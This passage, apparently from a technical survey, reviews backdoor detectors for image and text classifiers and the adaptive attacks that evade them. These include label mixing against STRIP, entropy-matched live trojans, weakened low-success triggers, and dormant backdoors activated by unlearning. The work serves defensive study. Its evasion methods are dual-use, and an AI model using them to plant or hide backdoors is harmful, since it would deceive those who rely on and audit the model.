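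To find out which values of $s$ are normal, the defender trains up to 100 clean "shadow" models on a small clean dataset and computes $s$ for each. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, the test flags a model whose $s$ exceeds that of at least 95 of them. Shadow models trained on little data sometimes have very high values, so the defender can discard the highest 20 as outliers. The threshold then drops to 76 of the remaining 80.

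**What the certificate guarantees.** Let $\Delta$ be the trigger's size, the largest distance it moves any of the $K$ images in pixel space. Let $\pi$ be its robustness, the lowest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that the model still assigns to the target class. If noise around the triggered image reaches the target class with probability $\pi$, noise around the original image must reach it with probability at least

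$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Delta/\sigma\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this exceeds the threshold $s^*$ set by the shadow models, the test is certain to flag the model. Equivalently, the trigger must satisfy

$$\Delta < \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(s^*)\right]$$

With $\sigma = 0.39$ and a threshold of 0.6, a trigger with 99% robustness is certain to be caught if its size is below 0.81. At 95% robustness, the limit drops to 0.54. A 3×3 patch that changes all 27 of its colour values by half their range has a size of 2.6, far above both limits.

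The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't check whether a particular backdoor meets the condition. But if the test doesn't flag the model, they can rule out every backdoor that meets the condition, though not those with larger or more fragile triggers.

Xiang and colleagues first used 50 random faint triggers per dataset, each no larger than 0.75. At the best settings, the test detected every backdoor on traffic signs and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 98% on CIFAR-10, and 72% on Tiny ImageNet. The certificate covered 98%, 84%, 98% and 40% of the attacks on these datasets, in that order, with false alarm rates of 0%, 0%, 6% and 10%. The attackers poisoned 8% to 15% of the training data because lower rates often produced weak backdoors.

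Coverage was lower for common triggers. The first number in each cell is the share of backdoors detected and the second is the share covered by the certificate, with no shadow models discarded:

| Dataset | Patch | Chessboard | Blended pattern | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 75% / 5% | 95% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 0% |
| SVHN | 75% / 45% | 100% / 100% | 80% / 75% | 0% |
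| CIFAR-10 | 50% / 5% | 100% / 90% | 45% / 30% | 0% |

Discarding the highest fifth of the shadow models raised the average detection rate from 77% to 89%, but false alarms on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 25%. The theory allows for this increase, since its upper limit on the false alarm rate with many shadow models approaches 5% without discards and 24% with them. Both limits assume that shadow models tend to have higher values of $s$ than fully trained clean models, as they did on all four datasets.

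In these experiments, Xiang and colleagues increased the noise until the shadow models assigned fewer than 10% of the noisy copies to the correct class, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. In clean SVHN models, $s$ averaged 0.445 instead of the 0.1 expected under mild noise. With this much noise, the test probably measures which class a network predicts by default when an image is too noisy to classify, as well as how close the target region is. The certificate still holds because its proof works for any amount of noise.

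Unlike MM-BD, CBD seems to tolerate class imbalance. Clean SVHN models trained on 3,000 images per class had nearly the same average $s$ as models trained with 4,400 extra images in one class. However, CBD can't detect WaNet, because noise destroys the warp that WaNet uses as its trigger.

### Raising confidence on unfamiliar images

TRODO, from Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, measures how easily a model becomes confident about images unlike its training data. The defender heavily distorts some clean images so that they no longer belong to any class, then makes small changes to the pixels that raise the model's confidence as much as possible. The score is the average rise:

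$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\text{conf}(x_i^*) - \text{conf}(x_i)\right]$$

where $x_i^*$ is the changed version of the distorted image $x_i$. In a backdoored model, changes that partly recreate the trigger offer a shortcut to high confidence, so the score should be higher.

The size of the changes matters because large enough changes could make any model confident. Mirzaei and colleagues choose the smallest size that brings a separate clean model's average confidence to 0.5, and they use that model's scores to set the detection threshold. They distort images from Tiny ImageNet instead if the defender has no clean images from the training distribution.

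TRODO doesn't compare classes, so it can detect a backdoor even when every class is a target. The researchers tested it on five datasets and eight attacks, with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%:

| Test | One target class | Every class a target | One target class, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| TRODO without clean training images | 79.4% | 79.2% | 77.0% |
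| MM-BD | 79.3% | 48.7% | 62.1% |

Without clean images, TRODO was no better than MM-BD at finding backdoors with one target class. Its advantage was in the other two columns.

On models from the US intelligence programme on backdoors, TRODO's accuracy was between 77% and 86% in the first five rounds but only 61% in round 11. MM-BD scored between 51% and 73% over the same six rounds. K-Arm, a detector that searches for possible triggers, beat TRODO in three of those rounds.

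TRODO's accuracy also depends on its settings. For CIFAR-10 models, it fell from 91.0% to 78.7% when the researchers replaced Tiny ImageNet with pictures of clothing as the source of unfamiliar images. It also varied without a clear pattern when they changed the confidence level from 0.5, with 79.7% at 0.3, 85.6% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.6. A defender without labelled models would have trouble finding the best value.

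### Random features instead of images

Yu and colleagues propose HTell, a detector that doesn't use images. Most image classifiers consist of a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into logits. HTell feeds random features directly into the head and averages each class's probability. If the highest average is above a threshold, HTell flags the model and names that class as the target.

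A linear head shows why this might work. Suppose it receives 512 features, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the target class's weights are on average 0.01 larger than the other classes' weights, its logit leads by 512 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 2.6. In a ten-class model with otherwise equal logits, that raises the target class's probability from 0.10 to 0.59. Yu and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor often changes the head in this way, because the target logit has to respond to features that clean images rarely produce.

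A defender could also read the weights directly, as DQ does by comparing only the average weights of each class. In the same comparison, DQ found 57.8% of the backdoors and flagged 15.5% of the clean models. The random features presumably reveal more because they also reflect the biases, the variation among the weights and any additional layers in the head.

HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model, compared with almost seven minutes for MM-BD on a smaller set.

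The comparison with MM-BD isn't entirely fair, since HTell needs much more preparation. Yu and colleagues used 85 models labelled clean and 485 labelled backdoored to choose the type of random features, the score and the threshold for each architecture. On EfficientNet, switching from uniform to normally distributed features raised the detection rate from 62.5% to 96.8%. For MM-BD, Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean model for the task, because a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect model.

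HTell is still useful for ranking models by how suspicious they are, which requires no threshold. In collections that mixed clean and backdoored models, its average precision (a measure of how consistently backdoored models rank above clean ones) was at least 91%. Clean-label and all-to-all attacks may not make one class stand out, so Yu and colleagues compare the averages for all classes with those of known clean models. For clean-label attacks, this comparison found 86 of 88 backdoors and flagged 3 of 30 clean models.

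### Ordinary words can be as convincing as a trigger

Searching for the largest margin works poorly for text, because a defender can make a classifier almost certain without finding the trigger. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Flan-T5-small, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They backdoored one copy so that the trigger "Tell me seriously" always made it call a negative review positive.

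They then added candidate phrases to reviews and measured the average probability of the original class minus that of the target class. The lowest possible value is −1, which means the phrase makes the model certain of the target class. For three-token phrases, the lowest value was −0.999 in the backdoored model and −0.9967 in the clean one.

The phrases behind these values had little to do with the trigger. The top-ranked phrase was "rolls deeply eficient" in the backdoored model and "infectious thoroughly incontournable" in the clean model. The real trigger scored −0.9883 and ranked 1,892nd.

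Strong sentiment words are real evidence of a review's sentiment, and a few of them can outweigh the rest of the review. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a margin of −5 on a negative review. A trigger that adds 12 raises the margin to 7, and so do three words of praise that add 4 each. A vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens contains many such combinations for both clean and backdoored models.

Li and colleagues use probabilities instead of logits, and probabilities saturate, which hides part of the difference between the two models. If each model gave every review the same probabilities, −0.999 and −0.9967 would correspond to logit margins of 7.6 and 6.4. The gap is wider in logits, but comparing a single pair of models isn't enough to tell whether it exceeds the normal variation between clean models.

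A list of forbidden sentiment words would not solve the problem. The word "seriously" by itself made the backdoored model at least 98% sure of "positive", so a rule that excluded words with a strong effect would probably exclude part of the trigger too.

Li and colleagues instead extend Yang's method to text. They look at how a phrase $z$ changes the model's internal representation of a text, and penalise changes that point towards ordinary texts of the target class. The search minimises

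$$J(z) = M(z) + \lambda\, C(z)$$

where $M$ is the difference in probabilities and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. $C$ is the average cosine similarity between the change that the phrase causes and the direction from the original text to a target-class text. Words of praise should have a high similarity, because they make a review resemble a positive one. A neutral trigger changes the prediction by a different route.

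With $\lambda = 50$, the ranking of single words changed as follows:

| Word | $M$ | $C$ | $J$ | Rank by $M$ | Rank by $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The defender chooses $\lambda$ and the layer for measuring similarity by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and picking the settings that best detect it. The final decision still depends on the margin, but only for phrases that remain after the penalty.

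The researchers ran two versions of the search. One tries actual words, and the other adjusts embeddings. They tested both on film reviews with two classes and on questions with seven topics. Each cell gives the backdoored models detected with the right target class, followed by the clean models flagged:

| Model and task | Margin alone | Penalty, word search | Penalty, embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
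| Flan-T5-small, two classes | 0 of 80 / 10 of 10 | 77 of 80 / 0 of 10 | 71 of 80 / 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, seven classes | 0 of 40 / 10 of 10 | 38 of 40 / 1 of 10 | 35 of 40 / 2 of 10 |

The word search can also recover the trigger, but it took about 23 hours on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 minutes for the embedding search.

The penalty can hide a trigger made of ordinary target-class words. Both versions missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". However, that backdoor was less precise, since other words of praise also activated it, with a median attack success rate (ASR) of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously".

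## What happens when the attacker knows the confidence test?

An attacker who knows the test can often evade it, because a backdoor can work without the near-certain predictions that most confidence tests look for. Some evasive attacks lose almost no accuracy or success rate, while others triple the errors on clean inputs, need several triggers at once or work on only a few inputs. Some reported evasions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the test had already failed against the ordinary attack.

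### The target class only has to lead

A classifier predicts whichever class has the highest probability. With ten classes, a triggered input goes to the target class if that class has a probability of 0.20 and each of the other nine has 0.089. The logit margin is only 0.81, and the entropy is 3.26 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32. The attacker gets the same label as with a probability of 0.99, so the attack does not need near-certain predictions. Standard attacks produce them because they give every training sample with the trigger the same label.

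Wang and colleagues argue in *Confidence Matters* that an effective attack usually needs high confidence. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it bounds the loss on clean data, not the attack success rate (ASR). Their measurements come from attacks not designed to keep confidence low. Wang and colleagues also allow for an attacker who tunes the poisoning rate to reduce confidence.

The claim still has some merit, because the target class has to lead on each input, and the size of its lead, the margin, varies between inputs. Suppose the margins on triggered inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the average margin is 0.81, the model predicts the target class on 79% of triggered inputs. For an attack success rate of 98%, the average has to be about 2. Low confidence and a high attack success rate are compatible only if the margin is nearly the same on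 every input.

Very low confidence, such as 0.20, would also stand out, because many clean inputs score close to 1 in the networks that backdoor researchers use. To avoid detection, the attacker has to make triggered inputs look like clean ones, which is harder than just lowering their confidence.

### Training labels that disagree

Cross-entropy is lowest when confidence matches the label frequency, so an attacker can cap the model's certainty by giving only some of the samples with the trigger the target label. Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, tested this idea with three kinds of trigger on four datasets, including CelebA, a collection of face photographs. They set STRIP to reject 1% of clean images. Each cell gives the share of triggered images that STRIP missed, first for the ordinary attack and then for the one with mixed labels:

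| Dataset | Patch (BadNets) | Sine wave | Slight warp (WaNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% → 99.6% | 0% → 100% | 1.8% → 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.2% → 98.9% | 82.5% → 100% | 68.0% → 100% |
| CelebA | 0% → 98.8% | 19.5% → 99.95% | 27.8% → 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% → 100% | 100% → 98.7% | 97.0% → 99.7% |

STRIP did no better against the mixed labels than a test that flags 1% of images at random, which would miss 99% of the triggered ones. It had previously caught nearly all the triggered images for the patch on MNIST and on traffic signs.

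Adapting the attack to the confidence test seems to reduce clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) only slightly. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points, and the ASR was at least 94.3% in all twelve combinations. On MNIST, the patch kept an ASR of 100%. The largest drop in ASR was for the sine wave on CIFAR-10, from 99.96% to 94.3%.

However, these success rates are for attacks that use four triggers at once. With one trigger, the average probability of the target class was about 0.5 in most cases, and Peng and colleagues found that the attack usually needed two triggers to reach an acceptable success rate. Confidence rose with each added trigger. By their formula, which treats the triggers as independent, a probability of 0.5 with one trigger becomes 0.94 with four. The high success rates therefore fit the weaker version of Wang and colleagues' claim, that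 success and confidence tend to rise together, but don't show that the attack works at low confidence.

Peng and colleagues also do not say how many triggers were active in the STRIP test. If only one was active, they measured STRIP's misses and the attack's success rates under different conditions, and the classifier may not have assigned some of the missed images to the target class.

Mixed labels were less effective against a detector that doesn't rely on blending. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes a model classify images of other classes as a given class, and flags a class whose patch is unusually small. Its anomaly score for the BadNets models fell on every dataset, for example from 5.94 to 3.83 on traffic signs. At the usual threshold of 2, it would still have flagged the models for CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces, but not the MNIST model, whose score fell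 from 2.20 to 1.73.

### A test that had already failed

The bottom row of the table shows why such results need careful reading. STRIP missed 97.1% of the triggered images in the ordinary patch attack on CIFAR-10, while Gao and colleagues reported a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0% on the same dataset at the same false rejection rate (FRR). The rise from 97.1% to 100% is almost no evidence about the effect of mixed labels, because STRIP already missed nearly every triggered image in the ordinary attack.

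Peng and colleagues plotted the entropies and unexpectedly found that quite a few clean images had very low entropy, although the average was much lower for triggered images than for clean ones. At a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, the lowest hundredth of the clean scores determines the boundary. If the network is nearly certain about the blends that produced those scores, the boundary lies close to zero and most triggered images pass.

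In Gao and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiments, clean and triggered scores did not overlap, so any reasonable method of choosing the threshold would have separated them. The two studies must therefore differ in their scores, not just in how the researchers chose the threshold.

The trigger is unlikely to be the cause, since STRIP failed on CIFAR-10 with all three kinds of trigger. The network is a more likely cause. Peng and colleagues used a larger one, with a clean accuracy of 93.6% instead of 87.2%, and CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which they randomly cropped and flipped the training images. A stronger network may recognize one object in a blended image and classify it confidently, but they did not test this explanation.

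The test might have worked with a looser threshold, because the two groups of scores differed on average. This would fit the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, in which STRIP caught nearly all BadNets samples but raised many more false alarms.

*Like Oil and Water* (2025) found the opposite problem when it applied STRIP to models trained to perform evenly across groups in the data. This training needs strong regularisation, which probably kept the models from becoming very confident about anything. Entropy was high for all kinds of samples, and no threshold caught the triggered ones without also catching clean ones. The developer's own training choices seem to have removed the signal.

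### Normal entropy under blending

Mixed labels make the model less certain about triggered images in general. An attacker who knows that the defender uses STRIP can instead target only the model's behaviour on blended images, so that the trigger can still produce a confident prediction on an ordinary image.

Gao and colleagues attacked their own defence, STRIP, by training a CIFAR-10 model to give low-confidence predictions for triggered images once another image was blended in. The model's prediction entropies for clean and triggered images became similar, so STRIP could no longer separate them. The attack success rate was 99.95%, compared with 100% for the ordinary backdoor, and clean accuracy was 86.6% instead of 87.3%.

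But the attack also raised the entropy of clean images above 3.0 bits, from an average of 1.11 in the ordinary backdoored model. A prediction spread evenly over eight of the ten classes has an entropy of 3.0 bits. The scores also no longer followed a normal distribution. STRIP already requires the defender to look at the scores of clean images, so the defender would see that something is wrong with the model. Gao and colleagues found the same abnormal pattern on traffic signs.

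This is probably because recognising that an image is blended is easier than recognising a trigger inside it. A network can learn to be unsure about blended images with the trigger by becoming unsure about all blended images.

This reply works because the shift was extreme. In the original experiments, average clean scores differed several-fold between datasets, so a defender without a comparable clean model wouldn't know whether 1.5 bits is normal. An unusual distribution is also weak evidence, because Peng and colleagues saw many low clean scores on CIFAR-10.

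In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) avoided the rise in entropy. Their attack changes a model that is already running, and they kept the entropies of blended images close to their values before the attack. The entropy distributions for clean and triggered digits were then nearly identical and in the normal range. STRIP would have nothing to detect, either in a single input or in the clean scores as a whole.

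This attack had a higher price:

| MNIST model | Clean accuracy | Triggered images assigned to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 99.24% | – |
| Ordinary backdoor | 99.12% | 99.97% |
| Backdoor with matched entropy | 97.36% | 95.16% |

Errors on clean digits tripled, from 88 to 264 in a test set of 10,000. Costales and colleagues still count the attack as effective because they accept an accuracy loss of up to 5 percentage points. A defender who had measured the model's accuracy before the attack would easily notice the drop, since random variation in a test of that size is only about 0.2 points. Someone who receives a finished model and doesn't know what accuracy to expect might not notice it.

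Entropy matching was tested only on MNIST, where clean blends have low entropy anyway. On CIFAR-10, the attacker would have to raise the entropy of triggered blends from almost zero to about 1 bit, which could be harder.

### Triggers too weak to survive the test

STRIP and several related tests assume that a trigger keeps working when the defender disturbs the input. Backdoors limited to certain source classes break this assumption, but an attacker can break it more simply by weakening the trigger until it works on only some inputs.

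*Low-ASR Backdoors* takes ordinary backdoored models and weakens the link between trigger and target class, leaving clean accuracy largely unchanged. It tests the original and weakened models with STRIP, Neural Cleanse, DeBackdoor and FreeEagle, which looks for a class that dominates the model's internal responses. All four detect the original backdoors but classify the weakened models as clean.

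The weakened triggers quickly stopped working as the researchers disturbed the images more, so predictions varied and their entropies overlapped with those of clean images. DeBackdoor, which searches for a working trigger, similarly lost its signal. On CIFAR-10, the best trigger it found scored 0.91 in the original model, 0.16 in the weakened one and 0.11 in a clean one.

*Low-ASR Backdoors* argues that a backdoor can be useful even if it rarely works, because the attacker supplied the model, kept a copy and can try out inputs in private. If a trigger works on 5% of inputs and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one that succeeds. The defender has to recognise the backdoor from a limited number of inputs that someone else chose.

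If a triggered input fails, the attacker can also make small changes to its pixels. In the experiment, an optimiser changed the pixels step by step until the model predicted the target class. This took about 30 steps on average for clean images on a clean model, and about 2 for triggered images on a weakened model, which suggests that the trigger still moves the image most of the way towards the target class. But the two cases differ in both the model and the image. Running the optimiser on clean images in the weakened model would show how much of the reduction in steps comes from the trigger.

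Blurring the images and reducing their colour depth removed 80% of the purely optimised attacks but only 0.05% of the weakened backdoors. The weakened backdoor is therefore more robust than an ordinary adversarial perturbation, but it does not survive STRIP's blending.

The relevant inputs for evaluating STRIP are the ones an attacker would submit. *Low-ASR Backdoors* shows that the entropies of triggered images overlap with those of clean images, but it groups all triggered images together, and most of them fail to reach the target class. The few that succeed may have larger margins and lower entropies, so a false acceptance rate (FAR) calculated only from them would be a fairer measure of the danger.

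Some attackers keep the backdoor weak only temporarily. In *ReVeil* (2025), extra training data camouflages the backdoor until machine unlearning makes the trained model forget that data. The camouflage lowers the ASR, which raises the entropy that STRIP measures and can hide the backdoor, although STRIP still detected it in one CIFAR-10 setting. This matters most for checks before deployment, because STRIP normally runs on every input and may detect the backdoor once it is active.

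Testing again after a dormant backdoor is activated doesn't always help. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) combines such a backdoor with clean-label poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped substantially both before and after activation. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, activation moved the triggered images towards higher entropy, whereas STRIP flags low entropy. A defender could also flag unusually high entropy, but would then have to split the same false-alarm allowance between the high and low thresholds.

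### Poisoned samples that fit slowly

There is less evidence about attacks on the assumption that a network fits poisoned samples fastest. *RAMP* (2026) reports that its clean-label attack on malware detectors, which classify program files as harmful or harmless, weakens the loss-based isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). ABL had already performed poorly on clean-label samples in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, even without an adaptive attacker.

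The attack in *RAMP* also evades STRIP. The paper adapts the test by adding harmless content to unused space in each file. Clean and triggered files had similar entropies on one detector. Triggered files had lower entropies on the other, but STRIP still failed to detect the attack.

Mixed labels should also interfere with ABL, although Peng and colleagues did not test this. ABL keeps the loss on ordinary samples near 0.5 and identifies poisoned samples by their much lower loss. If a network gives the target class a probability of 0.55 on images with the trigger, the loss on those labelled as the target class is 0.60. Their loss would fall below 0.5 only if the network memorised them one by one, which usually takes longer than learning a shared pattern.

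A related approach is to poison samples that a clean model is already unsure about, since these need a smaller shift to reach the target class. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) proposes this after observing that attackers usually pick samples at random, and that most of these lie near the centre of their true class in the network's internal representation. After poisoning, the most typical samples ended up farthest from the clean samples of the target class, where a defender can spot them as outliers.

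The linear argument from *MM-BD* shows what this could do to confidence. There, half of the trigger's $2\tau$ goes on cancelling the source class's lead. An image on the boundary has no lead to cancel:

$$w_s \cdot x - w_t \cdot x \approx 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad w_t \cdot v - w_s \cdot v \geq \tau$$

If $\tau$ is 5, the trigger needs to add only 5 instead of 10, so it is less prominent in a search for large margins. But on a typical image, where the source class leads by 5, the same trigger produces only a tie, so in this simple model the attack fails. Real training may push the margin beyond the minimum, in which case fewer of these failures would appear.

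### Defences compared under adaptive attack

Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, compared five defences on a range of attacks designed to be hard to detect. The attacks combine three changes to the training data. Some samples with the trigger keep their correct labels, the training samples contain only part of the trigger, or the same trigger leads to different target classes. The last two columns of the table, like the two before them, give the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered images found with the share of flagged images that are really triggered. These are the results for some of the attacks on CIFAR-10:

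| Attack | ASR | Clean accuracy | STRIP | TeCo | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 99.8% | 86.4% | 97.3 | 29.1 | 93.1 | 98.0 |
| Some correct labels | 100% | 80.2% | 7.9 | 47.9 | 88.2 | 90.3 |
| Partial trigger in training | 100% | 83.0% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Both of these | 69.7% | 82.6% | 10.4 | 20.6 | 92.2 | 97.8 |
| Target depends on source class | 97.5% | 77.9% | 8.7 | 1.9 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
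| Target depends on source class, some correct labels | 99.8% | 80.7% | 94.6 | 1.9 | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| All three, with the target also depending on the trigger's strength | 84.1% | 78.8% | 11.9 | 1.9 | 76.4 | 87.9 |

STRIP worked against the ordinary patch, so the drop in its F1 score from 97.3 to 7.9 shows a real loss of detection. The first score corresponds to finding about 99% of the triggered images, and the second to finding about 4%. TeCo's results are much weaker evidence of such a loss because it scored only 29.1 against the ordinary patch, although Hou and colleagues had measured an almost perfect AUROC for it against BadNets on the same dataset.

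One of STRIP's results is hard to explain. Its score fell to 8.7 when the target depended on the source class and to 7.9 with the correct labels, but it was 94.6 with both changes. On traffic signs, the same combination gave a score of 1.9. Mo and colleagues do not discuss the exception, which may depend on the particular model they trained.

The rows with a partial trigger also use a different pattern, which covers the whole image instead of a corner. The comparison includes no ordinary attack with that pattern, so the pattern may account for part of STRIP's drop.

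TED and its successor, TED-LaST, use the network's internal layers, not its confidence. At each layer, TED ranks all the clean samples by how close they are to the input, then records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A clean image of a bird might have ranks of 1, 2, 1 and 1 over four layers. An image of a ship with the trigger, which the model classifies as a bird, might have ranks of 60, 35, 8 and 1, because in the early layers it is still close to other ships. The changes from layer to layer add up to 2 for the bird and 59 for the ship.

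Mo and colleagues found larger totals for triggered images than for clean images of the target class in all the adaptive attacks they examined this way. TED compares an input with what is normal for all classes together, so a triggered image can look like an unusual member of some other class. TED-LaST compares the input only with clean samples of the predicted class, and gives more weight to layers that separate that class well from the others.

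TED-LaST's F1 score was at least 85.6 against every attack on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs it was at least 96.6, while STRIP scored 21.8 or less against every attack except the ordinary patch. But TED-LaST's defender needs access to the network's layers and a set of correctly labelled clean images, 200 per class on these two datasets. The researchers set the threshold to reject 5% of clean inputs, compared with the 1% that Gao and colleagues usually allowed.

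The comparison doesn't show how well TED-LaST would work against an attacker who knows about it. Mo and colleagues built their attacks from existing data-poisoning methods, and none of these attacks trains the network to keep a triggered image close to the target class from the early layers on. STRIP also looked nearly perfect before anyone designed an attack to evade it.

### Which costs can an attacker avoid?

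Evading the confidence test does not seem to require a loss of clean accuracy. A network that recognises the trigger can in principle output any probabilities on triggered inputs without changing its outputs on clean ones. The drop from 99.12% to 97.36% in the entropy-matching attack probably comes from that attack's design, since Peng and colleagues lost at most 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues' adaptive attacks had clean accuracy 3 to 8.5 points lower than the ordinary patch, but on traffic signs they all had higher clean accuracy.

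The ASR followed a similar pattern. It fell as low as 69.7% on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 100% for all the attacks on traffic signs, including those that STRIP missed almost completely. Only the attack in *Low-ASR Backdoors* is designed to have a lower success rate, and it requires the attacker to have a private copy of the model and the freedom to choose inputs. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't have that freedom, because they can't choose which photographs a passing car will take.

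If the target class leads by only a small margin, a change in lighting or camera angle can undo the attack, just as the defender's blending does. The attacker can avoid this by training the model to treat the defender's particular blends differently from ordinary images, as Gao and colleagues did, but this requires knowing what the defender will do to the input. The defender can make that harder by varying the perturbations or choosing ones that resemble everyday changes to an image.

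Low confidence is also a problem for the attacker when the system sends uncertain predictions to a person. If the threshold is 0.9, a triggered image with a probability of 0.5 for the target class goes to a person. To get the image past the threshold, the attacker has to raise the model's confidence again, which tends to bring back the stability that STRIP detects. The threshold does not stop an attack that lowers confidence only on blended images, because the original image can still pass.

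Such an attack is designed to evade one test, as is Shaik and colleagues' attack on RAP, a test for text models. An attack designed to evade a blending test might still fail against SCALE-UP, which brightens the image, or PSBD, which switches off neurons. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Costales and colleagues tried their entropy-matched models against a second kind of perturbation, so the difficulty of evading several tests at once is unknown.
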